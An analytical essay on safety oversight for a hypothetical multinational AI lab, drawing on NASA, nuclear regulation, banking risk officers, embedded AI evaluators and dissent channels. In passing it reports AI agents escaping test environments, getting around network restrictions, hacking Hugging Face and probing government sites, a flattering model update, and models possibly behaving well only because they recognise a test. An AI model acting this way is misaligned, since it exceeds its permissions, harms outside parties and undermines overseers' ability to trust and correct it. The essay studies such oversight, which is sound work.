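The evidence of schedule pressure at AI companies comes mostly from journalists and unnamed employees, so it is much thinner than the evidence about NASA. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a May launch date. One person told the paper that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

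The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some staff and outside testers had only days to examine OpenAI's new models, compared with several months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. That may well be true, but automation mostly speeds up tests that someone has already designed and is less useful for discovering dangers that nobody has thought of.

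OpenAI has acknowledged that, before it released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the update because the measured results looked good, and the model turned out to flatter users and encourage harmful ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days, admitted that it had made the wrong decision and said that testers' impressions could block future releases. The harm was far smaller than in the shuttle accidents, but OpenAI, like Boisjoly's managers, had discounted a warning because nobody could quantify it.

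### When AI schedules gave way

In 2026 OpenAI changed its plans several times for safety reasons. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra*. On 20 September an agent got around the network restrictions in another training run. By 25 September OpenAI had said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. Three days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

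The shelved release is the best evidence that a safety finding can stop a scheduled launch, since the company acted on its own tests before the model reached the public. The training pauses are weaker evidence because they came after incidents. By September, OpenAI was facing a Senate inquiry and a lot of bad publicity, so pausing may also have been in its commercial interest.

As far as outsiders know, OpenAI made all of these decisions without an order from a regulator. Its board has a safety committee that can delay a release, but it isn't clear whether that committee, the executives or the safety staff first proposed stopping. OpenAI has not published the test results that led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The reason for the September pause is also uncertain, since Press Trust of India linked it to the incident on 20 September and the Associated Press to earlier cases in which agents had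 probed government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards, but outsiders can't use that standard to check whether it restarted too early.

### Warning signs that an authority could monitor

An authority could look for some of these patterns before an accident. Repeated waivers are the easiest to count, but the total is not very informative. By 2003 the shuttle programme had more than 3,000 waivers for its most critical parts, and NASA had not reviewed over a third of them in ten years. A run of waivers for the same problem is more useful. In the illustrative nine-state lab, each waiver could expire at the next checkpoint, and nobody could waive a restriction they had imposed themselves. The third waiver in a row could require a vote of all five members. Under that rule, Mulloy's constraint would have reached more people four flights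 before the accident.

Managers could avoid the rule by renaming a hazard, as NASA did when it stopped calling foam loss an anomaly. The authority should therefore treat any downgrading of a hazard as a waiver unless new evidence supports the change.

A shift in the burden of proof is harder to count, but the authority can watch for questions that cause it, such as "Can you prove that the model will escape?" and "Do you have a mandatory need for this test?" Each decision form could record only whether the developers have shown that the risk is within the board's limit, so that "we don't know" counts as no. When a reviewer withdraws an objection, the form could also record what new evidence answered it. Thiokol's managers could have cited the tests on cut O-rings, but Mulloy testified that such tests took place at ordinary temperatures, so they did not answer an objection about cold.

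The authority should also record every request for data that management refuses for lack of time, along with who made it and how long the work would have taken. Before accepting a refusal, the authority should speak to the person who made the request, which Ham did not do. A state seeking to obstruct could exploit this record by asking for dozens of unnecessary tests and complaining when they were refused. To prevent this, each request could name the decision that the result might change, much as a state's veto request would have to name a test that could settle the matter.

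These signs also appear before many safe launches. NASA waived the O-ring constraint for six flights before the accident without losing a shuttle, so a warning sign should lead to a closer look rather than an automatic refusal. Setting limits before anyone is in a hurry also helps. NASA postponed Challenger's launch on 27 January because of the wind, which its launch rules covered. The rules set no limit on joint temperature, so that evening the engineers had to argue for one with the launch only hours away.

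## Reporting lines that keep the authority out of management's control

Before both shuttle accidents, NASA's safety staff depended on the people whose work they were supposed to check. The weakness lay in the reporting line, which is the chain that decides to whom a unit answers, who sets its pay and who can remove its head. A treaty that merely called the lab's safety authority "independent" would leave most of this open. It is easier to check five separate things:

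- who appoints the authority's head, and who can remove that person;
- who sets the members' pay and the authority's budget;
- who receives its findings first;
- who can overrule it;
- where its members and staff go to work next.

Access to the board may not keep a safety authority independent if management can dismiss its head. Paul Moore, head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, could take his concerns to the board's audit committee, but the chief executive, James Crosby, could dismiss him and did so in 2004. Moore later said this was because he had warned that the bank was growing too fast. Crosby denied it, and KPMG, which was also the bank's auditor, investigated and rejected Moore's claim. Moore's successor came from the sales side of the bank, and the bank needed a rescue in 2008. Whatever the reason for the dismissal, anyone who took the job afterwards knew that the executive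 whose plans they were checking could dismiss them.

### Functional and administrative reporting

Internal auditors also work inside the organisation they examine. The Institute of Internal Auditors, which writes the profession's international standards, deals with this by giving the chief auditor two reporting lines. Functional reporting covers the substance of the job and goes to the board, which approves the audit plan and budget, receives the results, and decides the chief auditor's appointment, pay and removal. Administrative reporting covers daily matters such as offices, expenses and personnel procedures, and usually goes to the chief executive.

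The division is practical, because a board that meets a few times a year cannot approve every holiday request. But a chief executive who handles daily matters can end up controlling the work too, for example by leaving posts empty for months. Computing time determines which tests the safety authority can run, although it looks like an administrative matter. The nine-state lab should therefore put computing time, access to models and hiring under functional reporting.

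Even a proper functional reporting line to the board does not stop managers from applying pressure. In a survey of nearly 500 North American chief auditors for *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015), Patricia Miller and Larry Rittenberg found that 55% had at some point been told to leave out or alter an important finding. The figure doesn't measure how many of them complied. An auditor who reports to the board can raise such an instruction with it, but still has to decide to do so.

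### What NASA built after Columbia

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended moving several decisions from shuttle managers to an independent technical authority. The authority would be responsible for the technical requirements, and it alone could waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under these rules, shuttle managers could not have reclassified the loss of foam in October 2002 on their own.

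NASA set up something close to this around the end of 2004. Its chief engineer held the authority and delegated it to senior engineers called technical warrant holders, each responsible for a particular system or discipline. Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator in April 2005, had replaced this arrangement by 2006. The directors of NASA's field centres now held the authority through their own engineering departments, alongside similar authorities for safety and for astronauts' health. Programme managers and the centres' engineers answered to headquarters through separate chains that met at the administrator.

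Griffin wanted the departments with the engineers and the knowledge to be responsible for technical quality. A small separate corps might have been more independent but would have known less about the hardware. The drawback was that the centres rely on NASA's programmes for much of their work, so a centre director has a reason to keep programme managers happy. The Columbia investigators had wanted to avoid this connection.

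NASA's rules also let a programme manager who disagrees with a technical authority go ahead "at risk" while the dispute moves up both reporting chains, provided the next level knows. This is sensible if the worst outcome is a scrapped part, but it would be reckless in an AI lab, where a model might escape during the appeal. The lab should keep the work stopped until someone has ruled on the dispute.

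The new authority's effect on safety is hard to judge. The shuttle flew 22 more missions before it retired in 2011 and lost no one. However, it had also flown 87 missions in a row without losing a crew between Challenger and Columbia, under safety offices that investigators later found seriously inadequate. Other changes may also have helped, since NASA had redesigned parts of the tank and begun inspecting the shuttle in orbit. The technical authorities were well established by 2024, when Starliner's investigators found NASA's leaders too tolerant of risk.

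### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear power. In 1961 it tried to separate the two jobs internally by having the director of its regulatory staff report directly to the commissioners. Until then, the regulatory staff had answered to the general manager, who also ran reactor development. The change gave the regulators what an auditor would call a functional line to the board, but the commissioners still wanted to build a nuclear industry.

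The development side also kept control of safety research. In late 1970, tests on a small model reactor in Idaho suggested that emergency cooling water might escape through a broken pipe instead of reaching the core. The regulators wanted more experiments, but Milton Shaw, whose reactor development division controlled the money, gave priority to a new type of reactor. At public hearings that began in 1972, engineers from the Commission's own laboratories said they doubted its rules on emergency cooling.

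The Commission's chair, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from Shaw's division in 1973. Congress went further the following year and abolished the Commission. It gave development to a new research agency and regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975 with its own research office.

The split did not immediately change how the regulators thought. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the new agency, whose staff had largely come from the old one. The history supports a separate testing budget more strongly than a separate organisation, because Shaw's control over the research did visible damage, but nobody can know how an undivided Commission would have handled the following years.

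A joint AI lab could copy the testing budget but not the whole split, because the nine governments would create its governing board to build frontier AI. The safety authority would therefore report to people with the same mixed duties as the old commissioners. A regulator outside the lab would be closer to what Congress did, and the ITER fusion project in France has an outside regulator.

### Risk officers in the banking crisis

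Banks offer statistical evidence on reporting lines, because many have a chief risk officer and thousands went through the same crisis. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012), by Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid, compares share returns and return on equity at 372 American banks between July 2007 and December 2008. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better than those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else, though this mostly meant losing less. Conventional signs of good governance, such as an independent board, had little connection with performance or even went with worse results.

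In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli followed just over 70 of the largest listed American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. They scored each bank on measures such as whether it had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its five best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how often the board's risk committee met. Banks that scored well before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. The scores mostly reflect the risk officer's status, so they are better evidence for paying the head of a safety authority well than for any particular reporting line.

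Neither study shows that the risk officer caused the difference, because cautious banks may choose stronger risk officers. For example, suppose 50 cautious banks each lose 10% in a crisis and 50 bold banks each lose 30%. If 40 of the cautious banks and 10 of the bold ones have a strong risk officer, and these officers have no effect, the banks with strong officers lose 14% on average and the others lose 26%.

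Ellul and Yerramilli tried to deal with this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference between banks in their attitude to risk. But a bank's attitude to risk can change. A new, more cautious chief executive might cut risky lending and promote the risk officer in the same year, and the cuts would then look like a result of the promotion.

The outcomes also differ from those that matter in an AI lab. Share prices reflect losses to shareholders, but a dangerous model would mostly harm people who own no part of the lab. The bank evidence suggests that a direct line to the board is worth having, but it cannot be used to estimate how much safer that line would make a lab.

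### Safety committees inside AI companies

OpenAI has two bodies that review safety, with very different reporting lines. Staff on its Safety Advisory Group judge whether protections are adequate and make recommendations, but management takes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board. When OpenAI created it in May 2024, its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, who left that September. Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reports that the committee became independent that month, with the power to delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns.

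The committee's position became firmer in October 2025. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a more conventional for-profit company controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, and made written commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The committee would belong to the Foundation and could require safety measures, including a halt to a release, even if the model met the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair would sit on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. On safety questions, the company's directors would have to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

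On paper, this does well on who can remove the overseers and who can overrule them. The committee also includes a member who has publicly criticized the AI industry, including OpenAI. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher who joined the committee in September 2026, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that neither the industry as a whole nor OpenAI was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked the world to judge developers by results that outsiders can verify.

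Outsiders can examine one result. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their test environment. The defendants include the OpenAI Foundation, on whose board the committee sits. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

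No court has ruled on these claims, and the public does not know what the committee had heard before July. But Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and if management was also unaware of the escape, a direct reporting line could not have informed the board. The committee's members are part-time directors who rely on staff employed by the company they oversee. They would need their own investigators to find what management has missed.

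Anthropic divides safety oversight among an officer, its board and a trust. Under the scaling policy that applied before February 2026, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided together whether to deploy a model, and informed the board and the trust before going ahead. From October 2024 the officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, so the same person helped to lead the research and to judge its safety. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company, can choose a majority of Anthropic's directors but was not given a veto over individual models. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent.

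### Outside evaluators with company laptops

Outside reviewers used to depend on what a company sent them. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it had a version with five passages withheld from the public, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. But in September, Amodei promised evaluators permanent, employee-like access and Altman promised to match it, ETV Bharat reports.

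Anthropic began to carry this out on 15 October. The company says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Six METR employees received laptops, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish without the company's approval, apart from limited redactions. Evaluators on the lowest of three tiers, including the biosafety group SecureBio, still need permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

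On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research would study whether models secretly work against their developers, METR would examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce would assess the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire would analyse models' internals during training. The terms are noticeably tighter than METR's at Anthropic.

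| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Tools much like those of the internal risk teams | Selected models, data and records for an agreed question |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone not approved in advance |
| Publication | No approval needed, and METR can explain any redactions | Apollo can explain redactions, but Transluce cannot publish results about models used only internally |
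| Duration | Amodei promised permanent access | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |

Critics immediately noticed the difference from Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such programmes, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

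The terms do offer some protection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by thezvi, describes both terms. It welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that their access is nothing like an employee's, and it points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

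The question of where people go next also applies to whole organisations. The same post cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's findings are meant mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so the arrangement resembles contract work, though it may still be useful. OpenAI's protocols include rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods.

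Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to that of bank examiners who work permanently inside the largest banks. But METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, while the examiners work for a public regulator and the bank cannot send them away. American law also bars senior examiners from taking a job at a bank they supervised until a year after they leave the regulator. Even with these protections, a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that the New York Fed's examiners were too deferential to the banks.

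### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed on 29 September 2026 combines several of these arrangements. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and name an independent board committee. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the committee would receive reports from both the internal team and the outside auditor or evaluator, and make sure the company fixed any problems.

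The AI Responsibility Accord gives reviewers a functional reporting line to the board, which is better than having them report to the executives who schedule releases. But the accord is one page long, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes, and does not settle who sets the reviewers' pay or who can remove them. It also names no common auditor or method, so each company can choose its own.

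By early December, both companies that had promised embedded evaluators had taken the first steps. METR was working inside Anthropic, and OpenAI had signed its four agreements and presented them as part of its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It is less clear what the other signatories (Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) have done. None of the announced terms lets an outside evaluator stop a training run or a release, so evaluators can only inform the decision and sometimes publicise it.

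### Reporting lines in the nine-state lab

The illustrative lab's safety authority can already refuse a model, so its reporting line has to protect a power that METR and Apollo do not have. The five parts could look like this:

| Part | Possible rule | Who could still get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | The governing board appoints members for one long term, and a tribunal rules on dismissals | States that agree on a compliant candidate |
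| Pay and budget | The treaty fixes a pay scale and a share of the lab's money and computing power | States that cut funding for the whole lab |
| First reader | The board and the director-general receive each finding at the same moment | Anyone who persuades a member before the finding is written |
| Overruling | The director-general has no power to overrule, and the board can change only the general risk limit, not a ruling on one model | States that loosen the limit for later models |
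| Next job | Members may not work for the lab or a member government for several years | Employers outside the ban |

Management would keep the administrative work, such as payroll and building maintenance. It could also add factual corrections to the authority's findings as separate entries. Otherwise, the authority might stop a model because of a misread chart.

The altered *Doing Business* ranking suggests that findings should go to all recipients at once. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes sending reports of dangerous capabilities to the project's leadership, its internal auditors and its risk monitoring team. Her model for urgent cases is CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to send warnings to all the intended officials simultaneously. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to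 less than one. Hastings-Woodhouse would also set the threshold for reporting a capability well below the threshold for stopping work, so that the board hears of a problem before it becomes an emergency.

Researchers may speak less freely to staff who report directly to nine governments instead of to management, and the authority needs those conversations to understand unfamiliar models. Its staff could keep desks among the research teams, as resident inspectors do, while the authority alone decides their pay and promotion. That would preserve some contact with researchers, but also some of the friendships that make reviewers lenient.

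A larger problem is that in this lab, as in CFG's blueprint, a reporting line that bypasses management ends at a board of member states. A state that cannot win an argument about a model could try to influence the choice of the authority's next head or the size of its next budget.

The earlier condition for preventing collusion shows when this exchange is worthwhile. Suppose management would gain 100 from a false finding and one state would gain 300. If management controls the members' careers, its favours have a k of 0.2 and the state's have a k of 0.05, so honesty must be worth at least 20 to resist management and 15 to resist the state. If control moves to a board that this state dominates, the two values of k swap, and honesty must be worth at least 5 to resist management and 60 to resist the state. If the state would gain only 50, honesty would need to be worth only 10 to resist it,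 and the move would make the authority safer.

The result depends on how much control one state has over the board. If nine governments have equal votes, a state that wants to punish a member of the authority has to persuade others, which makes its threats less credible and keeps its k low. Forethought's plan gives the United States a majority, so deciding the budget by simple majority would let one government do what the reporting line was meant to stop the director-general from doing.

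## Dissent channels for the authority's staff

A dissent channel is a formal procedure by which staff put a disagreement on record and obtain a reply or a ruling. The safety authority's staff could use it to raise warnings that never become findings, which even a good reporting line to the governing board would miss. Suppose an evaluator thinks that a model behaved well because it recognised a test. Her superiors read the same logs, disagree, and advise the five members to approve the model. She may be wrong, or management or a government may have persuaded her superiors to side with it. A dissent channel would give somebody else a chance to find out.

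Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes reporting channels, which ensure that leaders hear about a disagreement but require them to do little about it, from resolution channels, which are meant to settle it. She recommends a resolution channel for an AGI project because the most important disagreements would probably be technical ones about unsafe development. She would also open the channel to contractors.

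### A reply without a ruling

The US State Department has had a Dissent Channel since 1971, when many diplomats opposed the Vietnam War. An employee's message goes to the secretary of state and other senior officials. The policy planning staff must normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days, but nobody has to rule on who is right.

In July 2021, 23 staff at the embassy in Kabul used the channel to warn that the Afghan government could soon collapse, and urged a faster evacuation. The secretary of state, Antony Blinken, later said he had read the message and replied. Kabul fell on 15 August. The warning reached Blinken quickly, but its signatories could not force a decision on whether the evacuation plan was adequate.

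A diplomat who dissents from a policy should often expect no more than a reply. In 2016, for example, 51 State Department officials urged air strikes against the Syrian government, and elected leaders were entitled to refuse. But if a member of the authority's staff reports that a model cheated on a test, somebody in the lab should have to rule on whether it did, because that is a factual question, even if the answer is hard to find.

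### How the nuclear regulator handles a dissent

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the most instructive example may be the Differing Professional Opinion procedure at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In a directive of July 2023, the NRC (2023) set out these steps:

1. The employee first discusses the disagreement informally with a supervisor or the managers responsible, unless circumstances prevent it.
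2. The employee files a form that describes the agency's position, the opposing view, its importance for safety and the likely consequences if nothing changes. Someone who fears exposure can give an unsigned form to a manager who agrees to act as a surrogate and carry messages both ways.
3. A programme manager screens the form within ten working days and may try to arrange a quick settlement.
4. A panel, usually of three people, reviews the case and reports within 75 working days. One member comes from a list that the employee may supply, and the chair normally comes from another office. The panel should disregard the employee's qualifications and possible motives.
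5. The head of the office that issued the disputed document normally decides the case within 30 working days and gives written reasons. The panel's advice is not binding.
6. The employee has 15 working days to appeal, in most cases to the agency's executive director, whose decision is final. Contractors can file a dissent but cannot appeal.
7. The employee can ask for the case file to be made public, but the official who decided the case has the final say on what to release.

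The fifth step is the weakest, because the official who rules on the dissent runs the office whose position the employee is disputing. The procedure also applies only to positions the agency has already adopted. A separate "non-concurrence" process covers drafts. A safety authority would need something like it, because a dissent about a model's internal use is much less useful once the model is running.

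The process is also slow. The agency's goals are 135 working days for a decision and 77 for an appeal. With the time allowed for filing the appeal, that is about 45 weeks. One case concerned how the agency was closing a long-standing safety issue, the risk that debris could block emergency cooling after a pipe broke. Leeds appointed the three panel members in November 2008 (*Ad Hoc Review Panel*, 2008). The case was on appeal in July 2009, and the NRC (2010) released the file in June 2010.

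Staff rarely use either process. The NRC has a few thousand employees, and a chart it published shows no more than 25 non-concurrences in any year between 2007 and 2019. In an internal review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, Harrison (2018) warns that filings can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. Harrison collected more than 400 concerns about the two processes. The agency's case records confirmed the complaints about delay but had no data to test the others.

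An NRC official named Pruett objected when the agency let a reactor at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona keep running with one emergency generator out of action. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, reports in *NRC's Decision Making* that management chose three members of the panel reviewing his objection, the fourth was one of Pruett's candidates, and a majority sided with management. The majority may have been right, but Pruett had little reason to trust a panel chosen that way.

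The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice* describes a case in which a member of the agency's staff complained that it had been too strict with the Cooper plant in Nebraska. The agency had cited the plant for five violations in 2017, and the dissenter argued that no requirement applied to any of them. The panel appears to have agreed. A joint lab's dissent channel should likewise let staff challenge a refusal by the authority, because a state might obstruct the lab by winning over the authority's senior staff.

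### Fear of using the channel

An internal study of reprisals, attached to the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), reports results from a 2015 survey of employees about these processes. About 62% said they would be willing to use them. About 15% said they would not, and 82% of those gave fear of negative consequences as the reason. Roughly a third of all employees thought that using the processes harmed a career, and about half did not know.

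Yet the study found only about five formal reports of reprisal in three years. Many people who had filed dissents believed they had suffered for it, such as through worse performance ratings or exclusion from work. The agency blacked out the exact figures because so few people had filed that readers might have identified them. An earlier audit had found several employees whose ratings fell just after they objected to a draft, but it could not show that the objections were the cause. The small number of formal reports is therefore weak evidence of how safe it was to dissent.

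The NRC revised both processes on 6 March 2026. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the agency wanted to spend significantly less time on each case, and that the changes were prompted by the same law and executive order as its licensing deadlines. Its executive director, Mike King, told the magazine that open debate produces "a better, more defensible, more technically rigorous decision". Faster rulings would address the complaint about delay, which the records confirmed. But *How The NRC Lost Its Independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the President has dismissed a commissioner and replaced the chair. This could discourage employees from dissenting from reactor approvals, though it is too early to know whether staff have become less willing to file.

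### Escalation at NASA

NASA staff can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or dissent formally. In a formal dissent, both sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, and take the document to the next level of management. The decision made at that level goes on record, and the dissenter can appeal all the way to NASA's administrator.

In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recorded that they opposed launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on its tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, because they thought the danger was mainly to the shuttle and that, if foam damaged it, the crew could take refuge in the space station. Discovery flew in July and returned safely, which does not prove Griffin right. Unlike with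 Challenger, everyone knew before the launch who disagreed and why.

Writing the document together would suit the joint lab well, because it forces the two sides to find out what they disagree about. Escalation would suit it less well, because each step at NASA leads to someone with more responsibility for the whole programme, while in the lab it would lead to the director-general or the member states.

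### Staff who cannot go to court

An employee dismissed by a company for raising a safety concern can usually sue, but international organisations generally have immunity from national courts, to prevent host countries from controlling them through their judges. In *Waite and Kennedy v Germany* (1999), two programmers placed at the European Space Agency by an outside firm asked German courts to recognise them as the agency's employees. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the agency's immunity, partly because the men had reasonable alternatives to the German courts, including the agency's own appeals board.

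The usual alternative is an internal appeal followed by a staff tribunal. More than 50 organisations, including CERN and ITER, accept the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which ruled for Bustani after the chemical weapons body dismissed him. But employees must normally exhaust internal appeals first, and the lab may have trained another model by the time the tribunal rules. Because the tribunal decides employment disputes, it could also rule for a dismissed evaluator without considering whether her warning was correct.

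In 2018 the UN's Joint Inspection Unit compared 23 whistle-blower policies, covering 28 UN organisations, with five criteria for good practice (Cronin and Afifi, 2018, *Review of Whistle-blower Policies and Practices in United Nations System Organizations*). No policy fully met all five. Between 2012 and 2016, 18 organisations received 278 formal complaints of retaliation. They found enough initial evidence to investigate 62 and upheld 20, or about 7% of the total.

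Some of the rejected complaints were no doubt unfounded. But the International Labour Organization's tribunal ruled for the complainant in 66% of its retaliation cases, all of which came from organisations where staff had no independent appeal against an initial finding of no retaliation. People with strong cases are more likely to take them to the tribunal, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. The gap is still wide enough to suggest that the organisations were rejecting some good complaints.

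These policies protect people who report misconduct, so they don't cover technical dissent. A superior who interprets a test too optimistically has not committed misconduct. Nearly a quarter of the individual cases that Cronin and Afifi studied were, or had begun as, disagreements over policy or procedure. All of those complainants suffered severe retaliation, and half of the cases ended in resignation and litigation. These few troubled cases don't represent ordinary disagreements, but they are a good reason for the lab's treaty to protect dissent even when no one has broken a rule.

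The tribunal could order the lab to keep a secondee, but it could not order her home ministry to promote her or to stop threatening her pension. The lab could promise any secondee who files a dissent a direct contract for, say, three years if the home government recalls her. Yakimetz's UN supervisors wanted to keep him but had no such promise to rely on. Even such a contract would not help someone whose family at home is at risk.

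### What the AI whistleblower laws cover

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and since 2 August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. The United States does not appear to have a federal whistleblower law written for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 that would protect employees and contractors.

| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | Would it cover the joint lab? |
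|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Probably not if governments own the lab, because the act defines developers as private bodies |
| EU directive | Employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff | A breach of the AI Act | Yes for an ordinary company in the EU, but immunity could block enforcement against a treaty organisation |
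| General US federal law | Federal employees and staff of federal contractors | Among other things, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Only for an American agency, or a company working under a federal contract |

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to give these employees an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on each report. The EU directive requires most employers with at least 50 workers to acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. But the AI Act excludes models built solely for military purposes or for scientific research, so an evaluator who reported a dangerous military model might be unable to cite a breach. The directive also leaves national secrecy laws in place.

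American law offers uncertain protection to staff who dissent, even in a national project. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the US Office of Special Counsel considers it "untested" whether the statutes protect people who use a dissent channel. She adds that a "substantial and specific danger" may be hard to prove when experts disagree widely about AI risk. She cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

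The lab's legal form therefore affects how well its staff are protected. If the lab hired a Californian company to do the work, as Forethought's plan would allow, SB 53 would protect the company's risk staff, while the authority's own staff might have only an internal appeals board. The treaty could close this gap by writing the EU directive's protections into the lab's staff rules, adding dissent to the list of protected acts, and accepting the tribunal's jurisdiction. Under 17 of the 23 policies that Cronin and Afifi reviewed, the organisation must prove that it would have treated the employee the same way if they had not made a report. Some organisations ignored this rule in practice, so the tribunal should have to apply it too.

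### Who should receive a complaint

If the director-general's staff ask an evaluator to leave a failed test out of her report, a dissent channel would let her complain directly to the governing board, bypassing the authority's senior staff in case management has won them over. The board can discipline management, and a member state that obstructs the authority would have no obvious reason to suppress a complaint about management.

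It is harder to decide who should receive a complaint about a member state. Suppose the evaluator's home ministry tells her to skip the military tests on the network-attack model. She could complain to the board, but the ministry's government has a vote there. Sending the complaint to all nine governments would prevent any one of them from suppressing it, but the ministry would learn of the complaint and could probably guess who made it.

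Cronin and Afifi recommend channels such as independent oversight committees for allegations against the head of an organisation. In the lab, the member governments could capture a committee that they appointed. It would be better for staff to take such allegations to an outside ombudsman, whom the tribunal's president appoints for a single term. The states could pay for the office with a lump sum when they set up the lab, so that none of them could later threaten its budget. They could still weaken the office by amending the treaty. The host state could also refuse the ombudsman a security clearance, so the ombudsman would need deputies in at least two other member states.

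Member states can also use their money to improve protection for dissenters. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Should Enforce the Law to Improve U.N. Whistle-blower Protections* (2017), American law required the government to withhold 15% of its contribution to any international body that had not adopted good practice on whistleblowers, but the government had done so only once. The lab should not rely on such a law, because a government could enforce it only when the authority annoyed that government.

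### A channel for the nine-state lab

Anyone who works for the authority or the lab, including secondees and contractors, could file a dissent with the ombudsman. The ombudsman's office would provide a surrogate, who would speak for the dissenter and keep her name from everyone else. How well this protects the dissenter depends on how many people could have written the dissent. Management would find it much harder to identify her among 40 people who can search the store of test logs than among three evaluators who have seen a particular log, which is another reason to give the authority's staff wide access.

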